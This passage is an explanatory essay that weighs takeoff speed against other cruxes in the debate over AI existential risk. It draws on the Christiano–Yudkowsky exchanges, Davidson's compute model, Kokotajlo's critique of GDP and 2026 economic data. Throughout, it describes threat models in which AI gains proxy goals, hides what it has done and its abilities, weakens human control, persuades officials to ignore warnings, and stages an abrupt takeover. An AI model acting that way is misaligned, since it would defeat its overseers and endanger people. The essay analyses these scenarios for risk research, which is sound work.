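# How much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from takeoff speed

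## The disagreement to be explained and what counts as a crux

Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Informed people's estimates of the probability range from well under one percent to near certainty. A common explanation is that they disagree about how fast AI will advance during takeoff, the period when it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rival explanations are based on other disagreements, mainly about whether AI systems will keep pursuing the goals their developers intend as they grow more capable, and how competently companies, governments and the public would respond to the danger.

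### Why alignment might fail

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives a short version of the case for worry. Paul Christiano used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. His argument starts from reinforcement learning, the training method in which an AI agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so the agent may end up with goals that merely accompanied high scores during training. For many such goals, it would be useful to gather resources, weaken human control and hide what it has done. Christiano writes that this long looked possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggest it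 is more than theory.

People can switch off a weak AI system that has the wrong goals, but they might not be able to switch off a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost everything. Christiano expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could then die. In his view, superintelligence could also come quickly, through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and each improvement speeds up the next. He writes that within six months of fully automating AI research, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it has in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

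Newcomers to the debate tend to have objections ready. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill anybody. The usual reply is that an agent that reliably steers towards some outcome is dangerous whether or not "want" is the right word. Gowers now puts his old arguments in the bottom layer of the debate, which consists of objections that occur to everyone first and that the other side has had answers to for years.

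### How far apart the estimates are

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of doom. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed a colleague's resignation post and added his own estimate, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Other estimates appear in Axios' round-up *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and The New York Times' profile of the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). The lowest come from a 2022 tournament in which AI experts debated superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarises the results.

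| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no date | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he was talking to, no date | The New York Times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly", no date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction, no date | Axios |
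| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | irreversible loss of control within three years | Christiano |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction within ten years | Axios |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | extinction through AI by 2100 | 80,000 Hours |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | extinction through AI by 2100 | 80,000 Hours |

These numbers measure different things. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. A given probability of doom within three years is also a much stronger claim than the same probability within a century. Most of the numbers are not based on a calculation. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, and Christiano says his figures express subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model. Harford (2026), in *The problem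 with P(doom)*, mocks the practice as making up a number to avoid thinking about the details.

A person's estimate can also change quickly. In September Christiano put the risk over the next year at 4%. Ten weeks later he told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". All of this is a reason to ignore small differences, but definitions and loose guessing can hardly explain the whole gap between 0.38% and 99.5%.

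### Two gaps that people run together

One disagreement is between pessimists, who think catastrophe is the likely outcome on the present course, and moderates, who think it is a serious risk but not the likely outcome. The best-known pessimists are Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano has long been the standard example of a moderate.

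The two camps can sound alike when they talk about what to do. Yudkowsky wants to shut the technology down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. The label "moderate" also fits him less well than it used to. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at a lecture in Toronto that month, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. His overall estimates are lower.

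The other disagreement is between everyone who is seriously concerned and the sceptics, who put the risk this century at about one percent or less. The superforecasters are sceptics, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun probably is too. He declines to give a number but told people to expect doom to be "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Sceptics don't necessarily doubt that powerful AI is coming. Both groups in the tournament put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, but they debated the risk at length and barely converged on it.

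Most numerical studies have measured the gap between the concerned and the sceptics, while most discussion of takeoff is about the gap between pessimists and moderates. The two gaps differ in size and in who is on each side. The tournament's experts and superforecasters were less than three percentage points apart, though their probabilities differed eightfold. Yudkowsky and a moderate who puts the risk at 20% are about eighty points apart. The tournament's AI experts, who made up its worried side, would seem much less worried than Hinton or Hubinger.

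A belief that explains one gap well may explain little of the other. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that she has noticed people's views on AI risk go closely with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. At one end, mainstream economists expect a 2050 with a slightly larger population and slightly better medicine. At the other, Yudkowsky and Soares expect someone to work out rather suddenly how to build extreme superintelligence. But Cotra also thinks nearly everyone worried about existential risk expects extreme, AI-driven progress in the coming decades. If she is right, the expected speed-up separates the worried from the sceptics but does much less to separate Soares from Christiano. Those two might still dispute whether the world passes through intermediate stages on the way to that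 progress.

### The takeoff explanation in its simplest form

Intermediate stages matter because they give people time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a debate the two held around the end of 2021, explains this clearly. In a slow takeoff, AI visibly transforms the world before it is able to end it. Governments have time to get involved, and developers can test systems slightly below human level, see how they fail and fix the failures, so nobody has to get every detail right in advance. In a fast takeoff, there is little or no warning, and a solution to alignment must be ready before anyone has a dangerous system to try it on. So a person who expects a fast takeoff should assign a higher probability to catastrophe than a person who expects a slow one, even if they agree about everything else.

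"Speed" can mean several things here, from the growth of world output to sudden jumps in what the best systems can do, and the simple version does not specify which. Still, it has support from people on the moderate side. Christiano writes that an intelligence explosion would make the technical problem of alignment harder and quickly raise the stakes of failure. Cotra notes that the companies plan to use early, powerful AI to make later AI safe, and that the period in which this could work might last a year or less.

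There are also reasons to doubt that takeoff speed explains all of the disagreement. A slow takeoff could still be dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would bring many competing companies and states, with plenty of chances to influence events but nobody in charge, whereas a fast one might leave a single careful developer in control.

A second difficulty is that Christiano and Yudkowsky seem to have disagreed about what happens in a fast takeoff as well as about how likely one is. At the time of the debate, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If he had also shared Yudkowsky's near certainty that a fast takeoff ends in disaster, his probability of an AI takeover would have been at least about 33%. In 2023 he published a figure of 22%, according to Longterm Wiki. Even if he had thought slow takeoffs perfectly safe, that figure would imply a risk of at most two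 in three given a fast one. This is a rough check, because the two estimates come from different dates and rest on different definitions.

Yudkowsky's pessimism also has other sources. Lawfare quotes the opening of a 2022 post, where he declares that humanity will not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". He is judging how difficult alignment is and how people will respond to it, and neither judgement mentions speed.

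### Three meanings of "crux"

To find out what besides speed divides people, researchers look for the cruxes of the disagreement. They use the word in three ways.

In the loosest sense, a crux is any point on which two people differ, though "point of difference" is a better name for that. In a stricter sense, it is a question whose answer would change one person's mind about the main question. This is a personal crux, and someone else in the same argument may not care about it. The strictest sense is a shared crux, a question whose answer would bring two people closer together.

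The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about self-driving cars is not a crux, because settling it need not change either man's estimate of the danger from AI. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, Christiano expected AI to be driving cars and adding to economic output well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, since regulators can delay the cars but not the destruction. If the cars go on sale in good time, Yudkowsky would keep his view, because a few years of useful cars would not make superintelligence safe. If regulators keep the cars off the roads, Christiano could reasonably attribute the delay to the regulators and keep his view of AI.

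Resolving a personal crux may also leave the gap between two people unchanged. If a new experiment showed alignment methods working better than anyone expected, a pessimist might lower their estimate of the risk from 90% to 80% and a moderate from 20% to 10%. The result would matter to both of them, but they would still be seventy percentage points apart.

The pace of AI progress now looks like a personal crux for Christiano. Constantin reported that when Christiano explained in November what had changed his view, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Such evidence will tend to bring a moderate closer to Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky's estimate is already 99.5% and has almost no room to rise.

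*Double Crux* presents an earlier, stricter version of the idea of a shared crux. The essay describes a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B such that both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". They still disagree about B, but they now agree that A depends on it, and the essay counts that as progress even before they settle B. Few questions about AI meet this standard, because an answer usually just shifts the probability a person assigns to a claim, and it may do so for only one of the two people.

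Inventories of cruxes use the word in different senses. Plain lists mostly collect points of difference, as the lists that Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote in 2022 largely do. So does *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that sorts dozens of questions under AI timelines, the probability of doom, takeoff and particular lines of research. Its compiler remarks that the true cruxes would be a much smaller set of questions, whose answers determine all the rest. Maps such as the one from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project come closer to personal cruxes, because they link the questions and let a reader trace how a different answer to one would change the conclusion. Estimates that split the risk into premises start from points of difference, but readers can then swap one person's number for another's and see how much the total changes. Surveys and recorded debates show where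 people differ but seldom what would change their minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, went further by asking concerned and sceptical forecasters how far particular answers would move them, and used formulas to score each question both as a personal crux and as a shared one.

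## Four different things called takeoff speed

The simple version of the takeoff explanation doesn't specify what moves fast. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, separates four questions: whether AI's abilities will jump around human level, whether there will be an intelligence explosion, how fast the economy will grow, and whether power will end up with one system or with many. A person can expect speed in one of these senses and not in another, so how much of the disagreement "takeoff speed" explains depends on which sense is meant.

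The reference point for all four is high-level machine intelligence, the project's term for machines that, alone or together, can do or quickly learn to do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. A plainer name is "human-level AI".

### Jumps, explosions, growth and concentration

A capability discontinuity is a very large and sudden jump in what AI can do, compared with the earlier trend. The jump might take AI up to human level if only one or two breakthroughs were missing, so that the last one made up a large part of the problem, or if the other pieces didn't work until the last one was in place. The project's example of the second case is a computer emulation of a human brain, since 99% of the work towards one would presumably give far less than 99% of its abilities. Or the jump might start at human level and end far above it, for instance because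 developers found the right algorithm when they already had enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

The project counts AI's improvement of its own software or hardware as an intelligence explosion only if progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. It keeps this out of its definition of a discontinuity, which covers only jumps that do not come from AI improving AI. An explosion through software has three conditions:

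- Further improvements must not become steeply harder to find.
- There must be no ceiling just above human level.
- Progress must depend mainly on intelligence, and not on physical processes that nobody can hurry.

An explosion through hardware could happen even if no single AI system became smarter. AI systems would design and produce more chips, the chips would run more AI systems, and those would produce chips faster. Neither kind of explosion has to begin as soon as AI reaches human level, and some years of slower growth could come first.

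Economic takeoff speed is how fast world output accelerates because of AI. The project looks at growth after human-level AI has become a mature technology. If there is an intelligence explosion, the project assumes that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If there is none, it assumes a new, steady growth rate, which it estimates partly from how much growth sped up in the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Those precedents alone would suggest an economy that doubles every few days or weeks, but the project adjusts this estimate for how hard further progress in AI looks.

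People tend to include whether power ends up with one system or many because the other three affect it, though it isn't a speed. A project that makes a discontinuous jump has no equals for a while. Rapid growth also helps a leader pull away before others can copy its methods, and competition encourages secrecy. But the connection is loose. An explosion could in principle speed up every developer equally, and very high fixed costs could leave only a few leading projects even if progress were gradual.

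The project also summarised the positions of well-known participants in the debate, as it understood them in about 2021. Robin Hanson, an economist, had argued with Yudkowsky about the subject in 2008. The "takeoff sceptic" doubts that AI will bring rapid change, but does not necessarily doubt that it is dangerous.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Takeoff sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
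| Capability discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Output doubles every few weeks or months | Output doubles every few years, or more slowly |
| Power | One system or a few | Many systems | Many systems | Many systems |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, unlike the takeoff sceptic. The two disagree about whether there will be jumps, what will happen before the explosion, and how many systems will share power. Hanson fits neither camp. He expects no explosion and no jump, but the economy he predicts would grow faster than any in history.

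### Christiano's test and the growth rates it implies

Christiano proposed the most widely used measure of takeoff in 2018. By this measure, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because output would also double over a four-year interval that included the one-year doubling.

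If output grows steadily and doubles in *T* years, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 1 month | about 409,500% (output grows 4,096-fold) |

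Growth does not have to be steady for a takeoff to count as slow. Four years of growth at 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% would be enough, because together they double the economy. But if the economy grew by 3% a year until it suddenly doubled in one year, it would have grown by only about 13% over the four years before that, and the takeoff would count as fast.

"Slow" is a misleading word for what Christiano has in mind. Suppose output doubles in eight years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first four doublings take fifteen years, and in theory the infinitely many that follow all fit into the sixteenth. This hyperbolic growth would run into physical limits in reality, but the economy would still go from growing briskly to being unrecognisable within about fifteen years.

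A takeoff can also fail the test without being the kind Yudkowsky describes. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, but only 10–20% to the more extreme world Yudkowsky expects. His 22% estimate for an AI takeover is therefore weaker evidence that he thought a fast takeoff more survivable than Yudkowsky did. If only the extreme kind counts as fast, he could have thought it certain to end in disaster and still arrived at 22%.

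### Is GDP the right thing to watch?

Critics have objected to using world output at all. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but they require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that these abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

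Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy. For that speedup, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. But a single very clever system might become the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Or it might win with less influence, by persuading the people in charge to keep ignoring the few researchers who warned about it.

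He also cites European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is loose and that growth could well accelerate before the point of no return. He claims that output is an unreliable guide to danger, and the argument about delays supports this even without the history.

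Defenders of the economic measure reply that commercial use gives society its warning. They argue that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over, so profitable uses should appear first, and people will notice them. Kokotajlo reports discussing the essay with Christiano, who was not convinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before a much better one existed.

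Kokotajlo answers the point about useful applications in another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that AI might have to automate about 30% of the tasks people do before growth accelerates, and by then it might also have mastered enough of the others to cause a point of no return. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the original, added that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer forced businesses into costly reorganisation, and that such technologies can even reduce output at first.

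Defenders of GDP as a measure seem right that commercial activity would give warning, but this only weakly supports using GDP, because revenue, investment and share prices would show the change much sooner than world output. Kokotajlo himself calls the market value of the leading AI projects a significantly better proxy.

He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. Smaller failures would come first, so that people could learn from them. AI systems would differ from one another, many projects would share the progress, and awareness of the risk would be widespread. The world would already be changing rapidly and strangely. This definition comes close to fitting the simple takeoff explanation, because it describes whether people have a chance to learn and react. But these conditions are hard to measure, and awareness of risk depends on society as well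 as on the speed of AI. Including awareness in the definition therefore counts some of the disagreement about how well people would respond as disagreement about speed.

### Davidson's measure: from 20% of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson avoided GDP for a similar reason. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he considered measuring how long annual GDP growth would take to rise from 5% to 30%. He decided against it because AI's abilities might improve extremely fast while bottlenecks kept the effect on GDP small or delayed it. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

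In this definition, Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Cognitive" covers anything a person could do remotely or does with their brain, so it includes a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Nobody has to have deployed the AI, but there must be enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who now does the work.

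The starting point is somewhat arbitrary, as Davidson says. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add around $10 trillion a year to world output if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. World output is about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of it goes to labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion.

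To estimate the time, Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that training AI for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If human investment alone raised effective compute tenfold every two years, the takeoff would last eight years. In his fuller simulation, AI also speeds up research and growth, which shortens the best guess to about five years. When he lets the uncertain inputs vary, the median falls to about three years, and 80% of the simulated takeoffs last between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

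These figures depend on the assumption that abilities improve continuously with computing power and research. Davidson adjusted his personal estimates for the kinds of jump the simulation leaves out, and his median stayed at three years. His measure stops when AI can do all cognitive tasks. He thinks superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year, because AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold.

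### Cases where the definitions disagree

AI capability can leap while economic output barely changes. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, new technology takes years to spread through the economy. Weaker AI has made large profits, the public is alarmed, and there have been plenty of small failures to learn from. A dangerous system still passes the point of no return before economic growth picks up, and growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at around 30%. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though people had years of warning.

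He also describes the reverse case, in which a government takes over the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The test classes this takeoff as slow, even though the years of growth come too late to warn anybody.

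Davidson separates the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its impact for much the same reason. If developers align AI, he leans towards expecting it to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them, but about ten years for businesses to use it for nearly all of them. If developers fail to align it, impact could rise more suddenly than ability, because misaligned systems could act without permission.

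Progress can also be smooth and still finish within a year. Astral Codex Ten, writing about Davidson's report, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the next. The fastest tenth of Davidson's simulations contain no discontinuity, but they give developers less than a year to go from promising systems to ones that can replace all human cognitive work. A moderate who rejects sudden jumps but expects progress this fast loses most of the reassurance that the simple takeoff explanation offers.

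The hardest case to classify is steady progress that turns sharply upwards once AI takes over AI research. Suppose AI's rate of progress doubles after twelve months, again after six, then after three, and so on, so that all the doublings fit into two years. The end would look like a jump, but by the project's definitions it is an intelligence explosion, not a discontinuity, because feedback from AI doing AI research produces it. By Davidson's measure, takeoff might still take ten years if the sharp rise came only after AI could do every task. The result of Christiano's test would depend on whether businesses had used AI enough during the steady years.

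Christiano pointed out in 2021 that a smooth takeoff depends on people using AI in research as soon as it helps. If they could not or would not use it, and then one day started, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted in 2021

In the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that whoever can build something impressive can usually build a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal. So if a system could start an intelligence explosion that took a day, a system built years earlier should have been able to start one that took a month, and the slower explosion would have happened first.

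Yudkowsky replied that small changes in design can have large effects. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron causes an average of 0.999 further neutrons, but grows if it causes 1.001. He also pointed to evolution. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships.

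Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. AI companies select for usefulness all the time, so they should find such improvements early. This answers the chimpanzee comparison well, but it does not show that usefulness rises smoothly as systems improve, which is what the two were arguing about.

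They had trouble turning any of this into predictions. Christiano expected AI coding assistants to start with revenue below $10 million a year and to double it about every year. He expected spending on AI research to reach trillions of dollars, with soaring valuations and a scramble for chips. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

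Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep most useful AI out of the economy. In his main scenario, growth stayed at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true, but that neither stagnation nor a leap in coding assistants would surprise him much. This made his position hard to test. The two views make mostly similar predictions until near the end, when finding out which is right would come too late to be useful.

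Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one thing to bet on, which was whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave it slightly higher odds. AI systems reached gold-medal scores there in July 2025, which counts a little in his favour. But those scores are no evidence about economic output, and only weak evidence about whether the progress behind them came in a sudden jump or was fast but continuous.

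### The evidence in 2026

The AI boom has so far raised US output very little. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect is about 0.6%. These are total gains in the level of output, whereas passing Christiano's test would require world output to grow by almost 19% a year for four years.

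Newer figures support the same conclusion. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that official third-quarter estimates of both AI-related investment and AI-related imports went up in late November. Their contributions to GDP growth are about equal, and since imports are subtracted, they largely cancel.

Furman's estimate covers spending on AI and the effects of the stock market, but not the work that AI does, which would show up as higher productivity. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds small effects so far. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes.

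A stricter measure, which excludes the effects of adding labour and equipment and of working them harder, shows even less. By this measure, US productivity grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

Christiano was right about the investment. Furman describes data-centre construction as set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, share prices have soared, and Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other inputs have become more expensive. Yudkowsky was right that large sums could go into AI without much effect on GDP, though in the American figures the main reason is imports rather than bureaucracy. Those figures also understate the spending's effect on the world economy, which matters for Christiano's test, because imported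 chips add to the output of the countries that make them but not to American output.

AI's abilities have meanwhile advanced much faster than these numbers. Christiano's test is based on world output, from which he could have learned almost nothing about the mathematical results that made him more worried in November. Those results are strong evidence of rapid progress in capability, but they do not show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, because a system can prove theorems without improving its successor.

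Some of the warning that a slow takeoff was supposed to provide has also arrived without the growth. The public is already arguing about extinction, and investors have been investing heavily in AI for years. Awareness of risk, at least, is well advanced by Kokotajlo's criteria. The takeoff can't yet be classified by Christiano's test, because world output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one.

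## The 2022 lists of agreement and disagreement

In June 2022, some months after their debate about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano published lists of their views. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Both lists mention takeoff speed, but neither is mainly about it.

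### Yudkowsky's 43 reasons

Yudkowsky calls his list poorly organised, but it does have sections.

| Items | Subject | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Why people must solve alignment, and at the first dangerous attempt | 9 |
| 10–15 | The leap from safe training to dangerous use | 6 |
| 16–24 | Getting the intended goals into an AI system | 9 |
| 25–33 | Understanding what a system is thinking and checking its output | 9 |
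| 34–36 | Other schemes he thinks won't work, such as playing AIs off against each other | 3 |
| 37–43 | The state of the field | 7 |

Technical difficulty takes up 27 of the items. Speed has no section of its own and comes up directly in only three. In item 1, Yudkowsky notes that the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He sees no reason why AGI should stop at human level or leave people time to react. In item 15, he predicts fast gains in capability, which could break many of the conditions for alignment at once. In item 4, he describes a deadline. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. But this deadline depends on how quickly rivals catch up, so it could be just as tight in a slow takeoff.

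In item 3, Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. A slower takeoff would give developers more practice on weaker systems, but they would still face the critical try, and nobody would survive to learn from a failure on it. In item 4, he says humanity would be in grave danger if it had a deadline but unlimited safe retries, and also if it had unlimited time but only one try. So if he came to expect a slow takeoff, much of his case would remain, though he doesn't quantify how much.

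He thinks the first try is so hard partly because of what the AI would have to do. He argues in item 6 that developers must use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. In item 7 he argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do anything comparable.

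The last seven items are about people. Yudkowsky thinks that most safety researchers choose problems where they can appear to succeed, and that nobody has a plan. He also takes it as a bad sign that he had to write the list himself.

### What Christiano concedes about speed

Christiano agrees with more of this than his reputation as a moderate suggests. In agreement 7 he writes that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist. In agreement 8 he expects that once AI has a large impact, the world will become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes only months. He adds that such rapid change makes alignment harder.

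He also sees no strong technical obstacle around human level (agreement 10). AI's share of intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority in a few years, a pace similar to that in Davidson's later estimates. He doesn't expect a clear alarm beforehand. Agreements 3, 12 and 13 are about how badly society might respond.

On speed, Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore still disagree about two questions narrower than whether takeoff will be fast or slow. One is whether weaker AI will do a great deal of visible and useful work before dangerous AI arrives, and the other is whether there are thresholds beyond which everything changes. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's claims about takeoff speed are probably quantitatively wrong, but he finds the claims about hard thresholds much less plausible.

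Christiano may since have moved further towards Yudkowsky on speed. In 2021 he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, by his own test. In a 2026 online discussion of Yudkowsky's list, a participant who had just talked to him reported that he now put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%, by the same test. If that report is right, he now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but his estimates of the risk are still far below 99.5%.

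### The 27 disagreements by subject

Christiano states most of his disagreements without much argument and in no strict order. The table below groups them roughly, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Disagreements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will do before it is superhuman at everything | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 |
| Pivotal acts and politics | 5, 6 | 2 |
| Generalization and sudden gains in capability | 8, 9, 10 | 3 |
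| Learning about problems in advance | 1, 16 | 2 |
| How research works | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 4 |
| Ways to train AI and check its work | 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 24 | 7 |
| What AI minds will be like | 22, 23, 25 | 3 |
| Plans, and the value of Yudkowsky's list | 26, 27 | 2 |

The first row comes closest to the usual debate about takeoff. In disagreement 2, Christiano rejects the scenario in which a single AI suddenly invents nanotechnology and kills everyone. He argues that before any system can do that, others will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. In disagreement 3, he argues that an AI couldn't easily hide its abilities until then, because developers keep training AI to do impressive things, and training would weed out systems that held back.

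In disagreement 4, Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually, without a special point at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He thinks Yudkowsky expects extremely rapid self-improvement before AI can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research. The order matters because if AI is good at alignment research first, people don't have to solve the whole problem alone. Christiano writes that if Yudkowsky doesn't expect rapid self-improvement to come first, Yudkowsky's arguments about what humans must solve appear to be wrong.

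Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theory, reviewed Christiano's reply in December 2023 and argued that self-improvement may be special after all. She combines two ideas that Christiano had used himself. One is hyperbolic growth, here of capability *x*, with *T* as the time at which it would become infinite:

*x* = *A* / (*T* − *t*)

Here *t* is time and *A* sets the scale. The other idea is that a new technology starts out worse than the old one and later overtakes it, so the best available level never jumps.

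Suppose AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways follows this curve with *A* = 20 and *T* = 20 years, while AI designed specifically for self-improvement follows it with *A* = 1 and *T* = 10 years. The second kind starts at a tenth of the first kind's level and overtakes it after about nine and a half years. Capability doesn't jump at that moment, but it begins to grow twenty times as fast, and the explosion is about six months away instead of more than ten years. Anyone who watched only the best systems would have had almost no warning. Christiano's argument therefore depends on both continuity and his claim that self-improvement is an ability like any other.

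In disagreement 7, Christiano applies his gradual picture to alignment. He expects AI to contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, it should also greatly speed up alignment research. He admits that AI might fail to solve alignment, just as people might. But he argues that if AI speeds up both alignment and capability research, it doesn't follow that self-improvement quickly leads to disaster.

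Kosoy doubts that AI research and alignment research would speed up equally. Success may be much easier to specify in AI research than in alignment, which would also make training data easier to produce. This is a good objection, and it applies at any takeoff speed. Even if takeoff lasted ten years, AI that is much better at building stronger AI than at aligning it would make the situation worse.

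### Learning before the critical try

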